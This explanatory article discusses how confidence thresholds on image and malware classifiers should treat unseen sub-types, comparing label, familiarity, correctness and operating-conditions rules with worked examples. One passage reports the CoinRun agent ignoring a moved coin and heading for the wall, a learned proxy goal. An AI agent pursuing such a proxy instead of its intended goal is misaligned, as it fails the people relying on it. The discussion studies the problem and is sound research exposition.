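# Using confidence thresholds to accept or reject inputs from sub-types a classifier was not trained on

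## A classifier meets a sub-type it was not trained on

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers train a neural network to do this by running many labelled pictures through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Suppose the list is just "cat" and "dog", and the dogs in the training pictures are beagles, poodles and a few dozen other breeds, but not borzois. After training, a user uploads a photograph of a borzoi and then one of an aeroplane. The classifier will label each photograph "cat" or "dog". "Dog" is correct for the borzoi, but neither label is correct for the aeroplane.

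Here "dog" is the broad class, which the classifier has to name, and each breed is a sub-type. Beagles are a familiar sub-type because they were in the training data, and borzois are an unseen one. Most classifiers also give each answer a confidence score, and a common safeguard is to act on an answer only when that score is high enough. This safeguard should clearly reject the aeroplane, but it is harder to say what it should do with the borzoi, which is new to the classifier but still has a correct label on the list. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) mentions another example, a species classifier for biodiversity monitoring that keeps encountering newly catalogued species of a genus or family it already covers.

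### From picture to confidence

The computation runs in stages, which Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, writes out as formulas. The early layers of the network turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the features. The last layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each label. These sums are the logits, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

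$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, and the sum in the denominator runs over every label on the list. The label with the highest probability becomes the answer, and that highest probability is the confidence (the literature's name for it is "maximum softmax probability"). With a third label, "rabbit", added to the list, a photograph of a beagle might give these numbers:

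| Label | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
| dog | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |
| rabbit | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |

Dividing each entry in the middle column by the column's total, 158.5, gives the last column. The answer is "dog", with 93.6% confidence.

That division makes the probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows. Suppose a picture of an aeroplane produces logits that are all four lower, at −2, 1 and −3. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor of about 55, the factor cancels, and the answer is again "dog" at 93.6%. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, so a picture that matches all three labels badly can get the same confidence as a picture that matches one of them well.

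*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes explicit in its notation that softmax gives the probability of a label given both the picture and the assumption that the picture belongs to one of the known classes. That assumption is false for an aeroplane. Bendale and Boult had already argued in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that, for this reason, a system that will meet unknown classes should not force the probabilities of the known ones to sum to one.

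A small lead in the logits is also enough to produce high confidence. With two labels, a lead of one logit gives a confidence of 73%, a lead of three gives 95%, and a lead of five gives 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many confident mistakes to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax. Confidence also can't drop below $1/K$ with $K$ labels, which is 50% with two.

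In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why an aeroplane would produce a gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits. Training rewards features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may happen to have some of them while looking like neither animal. In one demonstration, they trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats, because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart.

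### The threshold and the three responses

The safeguard compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold $t$. If the confidence exceeds $t$, the system accepts the answer and acts on it. Otherwise, it rejects the input by withholding the answer and flagging the picture, usually for a person to look at. Dietterich's slides give the same rule in terms of an "anomaly score", defined as one minus the highest probability, and the input is rejected when this score is large.

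The system can respond to the borzoi in three ways. The classifier may label it "dog" as confidently as it labels a beagle, in which case it has generalized and the threshold doesn't affect the result. The system may reject the borzoi as an anomaly, as it does the aeroplane. Or the classifier may output "dog" with less confidence than for a beagle, in which case the choice of $t$ determines whether the system accepts the borzoi. Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes is right.

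Some invented numbers illustrate how the third outcome affects the choice of threshold. For example, if the classifier's confidence is 95% on beagles, 80% on the borzoi and 60% on the aeroplane, a threshold of 70% accepts both dogs and rejects the aeroplane. A threshold of 90% also rejects the borzoi, so the operator can choose either policy. But if confidence on the aeroplane is 85%, every threshold low enough to accept the borzoi also accepts the aeroplane. Lower confidence on new breeds is therefore harmless only if it is still higher than the confidence on pictures that have no correct label.

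### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Researchers sort unfamiliar inputs by what has changed since training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the data as a joint distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, for example from photographs to sketches, but the set of labels stays the same. Under semantic shift, the correct label for some inputs is not on the classifier's list. Many papers abbreviate semantic shift to $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$. They mean that new classes appear, as *COOkeD* (2025) spells out, although the formula also covers a change in how often the existing classes appear. *COOkeD* also counts covariate-shifted inputs as part of the training distribution, reasoning that a classifier should be able to classify them.

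On these definitions the kind of shift depends on the label list as much as on the picture. Compare the cat-or-dog classifier with a second one that has the same training photographs but has to name the breed:

| Picture | Cat-or-dog classifier | Breed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred beagle | Covariate shift: "dog" is correct | Covariate shift: "beagle" is correct |
| Borzoi (unseen breed) | Covariate shift: "dog" is correct | Semantic shift: no label is correct |
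| Aeroplane | Semantic shift: no label is correct | Semantic shift: no label is correct |

The same photograph of a borzoi falls in a different column for each classifier. Any answer from the breed classifier would be wrong, so rejecting the photograph is the only way to avoid an error. The cat-or-dog classifier could still correctly answer "dog", so a rejection could discard a correct answer.

Dietterich's slides give a real example of the second column. His group built a system that identified freshwater insects from photographs, to measure the health of streams. It covered 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency and was about 90% accurate on them. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the samples also contained small rocks, leaves and trash. In 2011 the group estimated that, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal,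 the system would wrongly accept 20% of images from new classes and wrongly reject 20% of images from known ones. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until someone solved that problem. If the task had been to name only an insect's broad group (beetle, mayfly, stonefly and so on), extra species from the listed groups would have been ordinary covariate shift. The rocks, leaves and trash would still have had no correct label.

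Su and colleagues object to this sorting because, in their view, an unseen sub-type "fits neither cleanly". Its label stays on the list, as in covariate shift, but the kind of thing in the picture has changed, whereas the usual examples of covariate shift change only how the picture looks. The label test still settles which answer is correct, so the table above stands. Their objection is about how a network is likely to behave. A blurred beagle is visibly degraded, but a borzoi can be sharp, well lit and ordinary in every respect except its breed. A classifier that loses confidence on blurred images may therefore not lose confidence on a new breed, and in their experiments it barely does.

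### Where the question came from

Two lines of work meet here, and they started from opposite ideas about what a classifier should do with something new.

In 2015, Bendale and Boult tested a softmax threshold as a way to reject unfamiliar inputs, using a network trained on 1,000 image categories and adding 15,000 photographs from other categories. The threshold helped, but they called it a relatively weak tool and said it rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Their replacement, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" option and estimates its probability from how far the network's final-layer scores lie from the average scores of each known class. They reported that OpenMax was still unlikely to reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones. For instance, an unfamiliar kind of shark tends to produce scores close to those of the familiar sharks. They counted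 this as a failure, which it was for a label list that separates hammerheads from great whites, but it would have been the desired result if the list had a single label for all sharks.

A year later Hendrycks and Gimpel made the softmax threshold a standard baseline. They used the maximum softmax probability as a confidence score to detect both inputs a classifier gets wrong and inputs from a different distribution than the training data. They measured performance on both tasks with AUROC, the chance that a random input the system should accept gets a higher confidence than a random input it should reject. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, although the wrong answers still had an average confidence of 80%. When they fed random noise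 to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average confidence was 91%, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher. They concluded that confidence is misleading as an estimate of the chance of being right but useful for ranking inputs.

The ranking got worse as the new inputs became more similar to the training data. A classifier trained to sort posts into 15 internet newsgroups separated those posts from posts in five left-out newsgroups with an AUROC of only 0.75. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached 0.61 on words from weblogs, with an average confidence of 93%. Rejection was the right response to the left-out newsgroups, because none of the available labels was correct. The weblog words did have correct labels, since a noun in a weblog is still a noun. By the later definitions they were covariate shift, and a good tagger should simply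 have tagged them. The 2016 paper counted both as inputs to detect because its only criterion was whether the distribution had changed.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the baseline paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls its score hard to beat. Li and colleagues think the whole approach is misconceived, but in 2025 they still rated the baseline as highly competitive.

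The second line of work, which shares an author with the first, is about generalization. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, introduced the term "subtype robustness" for the ability to name the broad class of an unseen sub-type. They collected 10,000 icons in 50 broad classes from the emoji-like sets of companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and held out 50 sub-types from training. For example, they removed ducks from the class "Bird" but kept other birds. They trained a network on the remaining icons and measured the share of held-out icons to which it gave the right broad class. This share was far lower than they thought it should be.

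Their revised paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), gives the reasoning behind the test. People can recognize a bird even when its species is new to them, and a classifier should be able to do the same if it has learned what makes something a bird, beyond the surface details of cardinals and blue jays. The only correct output for an unseen sub-type is therefore its broad class, and the test has no option to reject. The 2016 detection tests, in turn, gave no credit for a correct broad label on a new kind of input. Evaluating a threshold on unseen breeds requires both the option to reject and credit for correct broad labels.

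### Neighbouring tasks

Several research fields study parts of this problem under overlapping names. Anomaly detection looks for inputs that come from a different process than the normal data, without dividing the normal data into classes. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label inputs from the classes it was trained on and reject all others. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag inputs from a different distribution than the training data, which for classifiers nearly always means inputs with new labels. Selective classification, or learning with rejection, withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, wherever the input came from.

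Open-set recognition and OOD detection have nearly the same goal and differ mostly in how researchers test them. In Dietterich's example, an open-set test trains a classifier on the digits 1 to 5 and then presents all ten digits, while an OOD test trains it on digits and then mixes in pictures of clothing. He considers the OOD test easier, because separate image collections differ in many incidental ways, and also less realistic, because a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothes.

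How these fields would treat the borzoi depends on how the user has defined the categories. Selective classification accepts it if "dog" is likely to be right. Open-set recognition accepts it for the cat-or-dog classifier and rejects it for the breed classifier. Yang and colleagues illustrate anomaly detection with a "not-hotdog" detector, whose designer has to define "normal" in advance and would ideally treat French and American hotdogs as the same category. They also offer a second definition of OOD detection, as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under that definition, even a covariate shift can justify rejecting an input. In medical imaging, for example, they say a user may want answers only on inputs that closely match the training data.

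## Deciding whether an unseen sub-type should be accepted or rejected

The operator has to decide whether an unseen sub-type, such as the borzoi, should be accepted or rejected before anyone computes a score. Every later measurement depends on that decision, because without it no acceptance or rejection can be counted as right or wrong. Low confidence on borzois is a fault if the operator wants them accepted and a success if the operator wants them rejected.

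Researchers have used four rules to make this decision. The literature has no standard names for them, so the ones below are only shorthand.

| Rule | Reject an input when | The decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Label rule | its correct label is not on the list | the label list |
| Familiarity rule | it differs from the training data | the training data |
| Correctness rule | this particular classifier gets it wrong | the trained classifier |
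| Operating-conditions rule | it lies outside the conditions in which engineers validated the classifier | the validation |

### The label rule

Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that whether an input is an anomaly depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is anomalous for a program that classifies scenes, but the odd setting should make no difference to a program that recognizes objects. In their view, wanting an object recognizer to be less certain about things in unusual places means wanting a biased one. One therefore has to define the task first, then work out which properties of a picture matter to it. Only a change in those properties is an anomaly, and a good classifier should ignore other changes, such as a different camera or heavier image compression.

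The cat-or-dog classifier should accept the borzoi because breed, like the background, is irrelevant to its task. For the breed classifier, the borzoi is an anomaly. Similarly, one of the tests that Ahmed and Courville propose uses 12 breeds of hound and treats a breed left out of training as the anomaly. They also consider inputs that fall between labels. A classifier trained only on lions and tigers should give a liger, the offspring of the two, a probability of about 50% for each. Low confidence is appropriate for the liger because its label is uncertain, whereas a borzoi is clearly a dog.

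The rule also has a practical purpose, because rejecting inputs the classifier would have got right makes a system less useful. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a loss of availability, the engineering term for a system's readiness to deliver a correct service.

The rule's weakness is that the classifier may choose the wrong label even when the correct one is on the list, such as by labelling the borzoi a cat.

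### The familiarity rule

The argument for rejecting everything unlike the training data is based on how accuracy is measured. Engineers usually test a classifier on pictures held back from the same collection as its training set. If that collection includes beagles and poodles but no borzois, a score of 98% is good evidence about other beagles and poodles, but much weaker evidence about borzois.

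*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) turns this reasoning into a condition on each answer. The method measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest training examples of the proposed class. If that distance is outside the normal range for the class, the system should not accept the answer, even if it does well on the method's other checks. The method is meant for unknown classes that resemble known ones, but the condition also applies to a borzoi whose features lie far from those of every training dog.

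It is hard to decide which inputs count as different from the training data. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening the test photographs of CIFAR-10. Their network was 94% accurate on the originals, 80% at a brightness factor of two, 55% at three and 38% at four. There is no obvious brightness at which to say the pictures have left the training distribution. They also cite research suggesting that even ordinary test images require a network to extrapolate, which would mean that only the training images are unambiguously in the distribution.

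A rule that accepts only familiar breeds would reject a cross between a beagle and a poodle, even though all its features may look familiar, so breed is not as clear a boundary as it seems. The rule would also accept a beagle that the classifier mistakes for a cat, because beagles are a familiar breed.

### The correctness rule

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose to settle the matter by looking at what the classifier actually answers. Let $f$ be the trained classifier, $S$ the set of labels on its list and $U$ the set of labels that are not on it. A test picture $x$ has a correct label $y$, which may come from either set. Each picture then gets a second label, $z$, which records the right treatment:

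$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x) = y \quad \text{(accept)} \\ -1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \quad \text{(reject)} \end{cases}$$

The system doesn't know $y$ when it is running, so it has to predict $z$ by comparing a score $g(x, f)$, such as the classifier's confidence, with the threshold. Some invented answers from the cat-or-dog classifier show how the labelling works:

| Picture | Correct label | Classifier's answer | $z$ |
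|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle in daylight | dog | dog | +1 |
| Beagle in shadow | dog | cat | −1 |
| Borzoi standing | dog | dog | +1 |
| Borzoi curled up | dog | cat | −1 |
| Aeroplane | not on the list | dog | −1 |

The aeroplane gets $-1$ whatever label the classifier outputs, because every label it can output is in $S$ and the correct label is in $U$. The rule treats the two borzois differently because it applies to individual photographs rather than to breeds.

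Averly and Chao show that two older policies are special cases of this definition. If the classifier is right about every picture that has a label on the list, including the covariate-shifted ones, then $z = -1$ only for pictures without a label on the list, which is the label rule. If it is right about every picture from the training distribution but wrong about every covariate-shifted one, then $z = -1$ for everything that differs from training, which is the familiarity rule.

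Real classifiers fit neither assumption. Averly and Chao compared two networks on ImageNet-R, a set of pictures that show ImageNet's objects in other styles. A standard ResNet50 classified 36.2% of them correctly, and a ResNet50 from CLIP, which was trained on far more diverse data, classified 60.6% correctly. Accepting all of these pictures would mean acting on a wrong answer 64% of the time with the first network and 39% of the time with the second. Rejecting them all would discard every correct answer. These pictures differ in style, and a new breed may be easier or harder to classify, but the same trade-off applies to any group of inputs that a classifier gets partly right.

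Under this rule, the inputs that should be accepted change when engineers retrain or replace the classifier, because a network with a different architecture or different weights gets different inputs right. Guérin and colleagues pointed out this drawback when they defined the same target under the name "out-of-model-scope detection". On ImageNet-R, replacing the standard ResNet50 with the CLIP version changes the right treatment of at least 24% of the pictures from "reject" to "accept". On ImageNetV2, a newer set collected much like the original ImageNet, the same replacement lowers accuracy from 72.4% to 59.5%, so the right treatment of at least 13% of the pictures changes from "accept" to "reject".

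This makes the rule awkward as a standing policy. An operator can't turn it into an instruction such as "send every new breed to a specialist", and engineers have to relabel their test set after each retraining. The rule also doesn't reward a classifier for recognizing borzois. A network would satisfy it perfectly by labeling every borzoi a cat, as long as its confidence was low enough for the system to reject them all.

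Some researchers accept these drawbacks because the rule is clear. Comparing a trained classifier's answers with the labels in a test set shows which answers are wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the rule partly to avoid the ambiguous question of what is out of distribution.

### The operating-conditions rule

A classifier with two labels is often right by luck. Suppose a group of pictures contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, all too dark for the classifier to distinguish. It will still label about half of them correctly, and under the correctness rule the system should accept all of those correct answers.

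Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) object to this in the supplementary material of *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs free of ink marks, rulers and colour charts, and tested them on photographs with ink on the skin. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with purple ink and by 9 with black. Ink doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, so the correct label is still one the network can give. But some covariate shifts can hide or distort the signs that a diagnosis depends on, while the network remains highly confident. If its answer happens to be right, Anthony and colleagues call it "correctness by coincidence" and say the system should still flag the picture and discard the answer.

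A drop of nine points means about nine extra errors in every hundred photographs with black ink, but this policy would withhold the system's answers on the other ninety-one as well. The justification is that nobody can tell, for a single patient, whether the network's answer is based on the lesion or is a guess.

Safety engineers reach a similar rule by defining an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and making safety claims only for that domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, so the safety claims cover that sign even though the detector may not have learned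 it.

Whether the borzoi is inside the domain therefore depends on how the domain is defined. It is inside "photographs of pet dogs" but outside "photographs of these forty breeds". An engineer who has left a dozen breeds out of training, one at a time, and found good accuracy on each has some grounds for using the broader definition. Without such a test, the engineer is only hoping that the classifier works on unseen breeds. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed boundary between shifts a classifier should withstand and shifts it should flag, so they state the boundary separately for each experiment.

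Another way to guard against answers that are correct only by luck is to check which features the network used. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features the network should be using are absent, even if the picture looks normal and the confidence is high. For the borzoi, this would mean accepting "dog" if the network had responded to the animal's muzzle and ears, and rejecting it if the network had responded only to the lawn.

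The rules can also work together. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate monitors for operating conditions, departures from the training data and abnormal model behaviour, because each can miss failures that another would catch. The paper applies this approach to runway detection during landing, where a missed failure can be very serious.

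### Caution and generalization

The most general arguments for rejecting unfamiliar inputs come from AI safety, where researchers worry about irreparable errors. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda that covers robots and software agents as well as classifiers, Plaut argues that AI systems will inevitably meet conditions unlike their training, and considers three ways of coping without caution. The first, training on every possible situation, is impossible, partly because the world keeps changing. The second, constant human supervision, is impractical with many systems and may be too slow to stop an action in time. The third, training a system to generalize correctly every time, fails when the training data don't determine which generalization is correct.

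Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase there. Its training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The training data were also ambiguous in CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent succeeded about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and headed for the right-hand wall, a goal that had fitted the training levels just as well. Plaut concludes that a system should detect when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and do something safe, such as nothing, until help arrives.

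For classifiers, the corresponding aim is to answer "I don't know" outside the training set. An ordinary cat-or-dog classifier divides all possible pictures between its two labels, so "dog" covers an enormous region that contained no training pictures. One proposed remedy adds an "unknown" label and, besides the usual training penalties for errors and complexity, a penalty that grows with the share of all possible inputs the classifier labels as anything other than "unknown". The "dog" region shrinks towards the smallest simple shape that contains the training dogs, and it grows again only if engineers add examples near its edge. Whether it includes the borzoi depends on how heavily they weight the new penalty. The share is hard to calculate because there are far too many possible images to check one by one.

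The argument from the vase is weaker for dog breeds because the task's designers know whether "dog" means all dogs or only the forty breeds in the training photographs. The network can't determine this from the photographs alone. The designers can write down before training that a borzoi counts as a dog, whereas the coffee robot's designers may never have thought about vases. The dog classifier may still not have learned the meaning its designers intended, but they can investigate that by testing it on breeds they left out of training.

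Ahmed and Courville, by contrast, see generalization as part of what makes a classifier trustworthy. A classifier that recognizes dogs only when they closely resemble the training dogs may have learned incidental details of those photographs. Rejecting every borzoi would keep the resulting errors away from users but wouldn't fix the classifier. This is a good reason to train for generalization, but it doesn't show that a particular classifier generalizes. An operator can train for generalization and still withhold answers on unseen sub-types until tests show that the classifier handles them.

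### Three inputs under the four rules

The choice of rule matters more for some inputs than for others. The table shows the result of applying all four rules to the borzoi, to a new malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour) and to a skin disease that was not in the training data.

| Input | Classifier's task | Label rule | Familiarity rule | Correctness rule | Operating-conditions rule |
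|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dog breed | Cat or dog | Accept | Reject | Accept if the answer is "dog" | Accept if validation covered unseen breeds |
| New malware family | Malware or benign | Accept | Reject | Accept if the answer is "malware" | Accept if validation covered unseen families |
| Unseen skin disease | Name the disease | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The first two rows have the same structure, but their mistakes have different consequences. A photo app that labels a borzoi a cat briefly annoys the dog's owner, whereas a scanner that labels a new malware family benign lets the malicious program run.

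New malware families also appear routinely, so a classifier that can't handle them won't stay useful for long. *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark for malware classifiers, includes a test on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from training, mixed with 303,000 benign files. The baseline classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, which is roughly the average share of the files it flags that are malicious as the threshold is loosened to catch more of the malware. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.009 because fewer than one file in a hundred was malicious. The classifier had therefore generalized to many of the new families, although *EMBER2024* reports that it did worse on them than on new versions of old families.

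"Malware" and "benign" answers also call for different treatment. Accepting a "malware" answer for an unfamiliar file blocks the file. Rejecting the answer sends the file to an analyst, who would probably keep it blocked during the review, so the program is unlikely to run in either case. Accepting a "benign" answer, however, allows the program to run. An operator could therefore apply the label rule to "malware" answers and something closer to the familiarity rule to "benign" ones.

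The right treatment changes if the task is to name the family, because no known family is the correct answer for a sample from a new one. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a system for analysing malware in computer memory, sends samples that show signs of novelty for further checks or to an analyst, on the grounds that forcing a known-family answer may be unsafe. Recognizing that a sample is new is harder than deciding how to treat it. *FARM* (2026), a classifier of malware families, flagged 84% of samples from families left out of its training but only 20% of those from the vobfus family. Vobfus commonly installs two other families that were in the training set. Its resemblance to them caused errors in naming the family, but the same resemblance might well have helped a classifier that only had to recognize malware.

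The rules agree about the skin disease only because the classifier's task is to name the disease. If the labels were "malignant" and "benign", as in the ink experiments, an unseen disease would normally have a correct label, and the label rule would accept it. A rare infection is benign in the sense that it isn't cancer, but a patient told that it is "benign" may go home without the treatment they need. Ahmed and Courville want diagnostic tools to detect a new pathology instead of assigning it to a known subtype. With only two labels, the operating-conditions rule does this more reliably than the label rule, provided that somebody has listed the diseases on which the classifier was tested.

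### Questions that settle the choice

If no label on the list is correct for an input, the system should reject it under any of the four rules. If one is correct, it is worth checking that the action attached to the label still makes sense. For example, the label "dog" is enough to file a photo of a borzoi in the right album, but "benign" does not justify discharging a patient with an unknown infection, even when it is accurate. When the label is right but the action is wrong, the label list needs changing, and the operator should reject such inputs until it is changed.

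The choice of rule depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a needless rejection. Where errors do little harm and are easy to undo, the label rule is reasonable even for a classifier that makes some mistakes on new sub-types. As errors become more serious, the operator needs evidence that the classifier handles unseen sub-types before accepting its answers on them, as the operating-conditions rule requires. In both cases, the correctness rule is still useful for checking afterwards how many errors were accepted. The harm can also differ between answers, as it does for "malware" and "benign", and an operator who uses one policy for both will be too strict with one or too lenient with the other.

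Whether to reject an unseen sub-type depends partly on whether someone can handle the rejected input. A dermatology clinic can pass a flagged photograph to a doctor. A biodiversity project can ask an expert about a possible new species, though Ahmed and Courville note that a shortage of people often already delays the naming of collected specimens. Plaut concedes that asking for help may become unworkable when each supervisor has too many systems, and argues against deploying agents in high-stakes settings if nobody can at least partly supervise them. An aircraft on its final approach can't wait for a reviewer, so its landing system needs a safe fallback that works immediately. In a photo app with no reviewer or fallback, rejecting the borzoi leaves its owner without an answer.

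## Why confidence should fall on unseen sub-types, and the case against

A threshold can carry out the operator's decision only if the classifier's confidence differs between the inputs to accept and the inputs to reject. For unseen sub-types, the usual reason to expect a difference is an argument in four steps:

1. Training data constrain a classifier's answers only near the training pictures.
2. An unseen sub-type may lie somewhere else.
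3. An answer with less evidence behind it deserves less confidence.
4. Lower confidence should therefore mark unseen sub-types, and a threshold can pick them out.

Step 1 is sound. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020) explains that training penalizes wrong labels only on the pictures in the training set, so the classifier's output is "unregulated and unstable" wherever that set has almost no pictures. Two networks can give the same labels to every beagle and poodle but different labels to the borzoi, and the training data provides no basis for choosing between them. But an unregulated output can be high as easily as low. The paper's initial hypothesis was that classifiers would be both less accurate and less confident on unfamiliar pictures. Its experiments confirmed the loss of accuracy, but very confident mistakes also became much more common.

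Whether step 2 holds depends on the breed. A borzoi is built much like a greyhound, so it may not be far from the training data if that data included greyhounds. Step 2 also depends on where one measures the distance. Two dogs can differ a great deal in their pixels but very little in the features a cat-or-dog network computes, since its training did not require it to separate breeds.

Step 4 relies on a classifier's actual confidence, which may not match the confidence it should have according to step 3. Some classifiers become less confident on inputs unlike their training data, but the most common kind of neural network has no built-in tendency to do so.

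### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf accept step 3. They call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier, because it lets a doctor or a backup sensor take over. They prove that a very large family of networks does not meet it.

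The family consists of networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. Take a picture $x$, treated as a list of numbers, and multiply it by a growing factor $s$. Because the number of regions is finite and none of them has dents, the path eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the logits of labels $k$ and $j$ is

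$$z_k(sx) - z_j(sx) = s\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for label $k$ in that region. The first term grows in proportion to $s$ and the second stays fixed. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the confidence of the leading label approaches 100%. If the gap grows by half a logit per unit of $s$, for instance, a two-label classifier is 73% confident at $s = 2$, 99.3% at $s = 10$ and 99.995% at $s = 20$.

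The theorem holds for almost every starting point, as long as no two labels have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to break that condition. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. It can't prevent the effect because the gap between the logits still grows without limit after the division, so a confidence threshold can't catch these inputs either.

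Other designs behave differently. A radial basis function network computes each logit by adding up bumps, one centred on each training example, that fade with distance. Far from all the examples every bump is nearly zero, the logits are nearly equal, and each of the $K$ labels gets a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

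$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly the bumps fade, and $A$ is the largest total difference between two labels' weights on them. With two labels, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, confidence is at most 55% on any input more than about 2.2 units from every training example. This network behaves as step 4 assumes. Hein and colleagues consider finding a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem.

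The ReLU theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum and a photograph can't be multiplied by an ever-larger number. A photograph of a borzoi also isn't a scaled-up photograph of a beagle. The theorem rules out the general assumption that distance by itself lowers confidence, but we can only learn how a network treats a new breed by experiment. In Su and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unseen sub-types fell much further than confidence did.

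### Confidence as accuracy and confidence as familiarity

The phrase "deserves less confidence" in step 3 can mean two things. On the accuracy reading, confidence should equal the share of answers that are right, so it should fall on borzois only if accuracy does, and by the same amount. On the novelty reading, confidence should fall because the breed is new, even when the answer is correct.

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the test of unseen sub-types, but they didn't say in either version of their paper how confident a network should be on them. The 2019 version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, lists "unknown unknowns" among the challenges that other researchers were already working on, and cites the softmax baseline there. The sub-type test is in an appendix headed "A separate type of robustness". Hendrycks and Dietterich also avoided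 predicted probabilities when measuring how stable a network's answers are under small changes to a picture, because some networks are better calibrated than others. Their work supports the claim that a classifier trained on other birds should recognize a duck as a bird, but not the further claim that it should treat the duck as an anomaly.

Su and colleagues adopt the accuracy reading. They count it as a failure when accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, so a network that lost no accuracy on new sub-types need not become less confident. *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2023) gives an example that separates the two readings, a phone with a smashed screen. A classifier should still label it a phone, even if every screen in the training pictures was intact. The paper treats anomaly detection as a different case, in which an inspector on a production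 line, for example, would want to know that the screen was smashed.

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier is 98% accurate on beagles and 97% accurate on borzois, and is perfectly calibrated on both. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that it only ever reports 99% or 89%. These invented numbers describe 1,000 pictures of each breed:

| | Beagles | Borzois |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures at 99% confidence | 900 (891 right) | 800 (792 right) |
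| Pictures at 89% confidence | 100 (89 right) | 200 (178 right) |
| Average confidence | 98% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 97% |
| Rejected at a threshold of 95% | 100 | 200 |

This classifier is ideal on the accuracy reading. The threshold rejects 22 of its 30 mistakes on borzois, and 99% of the borzoi answers it accepts are right. The classifier fails on the novelty reading because the system accepts 800 of 1,000 pictures of a breed that was not in the training data. To satisfy that reading, the classifier would have to give borzois a confidence of about 70%. A threshold of 80% would then reject all 1,000 pictures, but 970 of the rejected answers would be correct, and 70% would be far below the classifier's actual accuracy.

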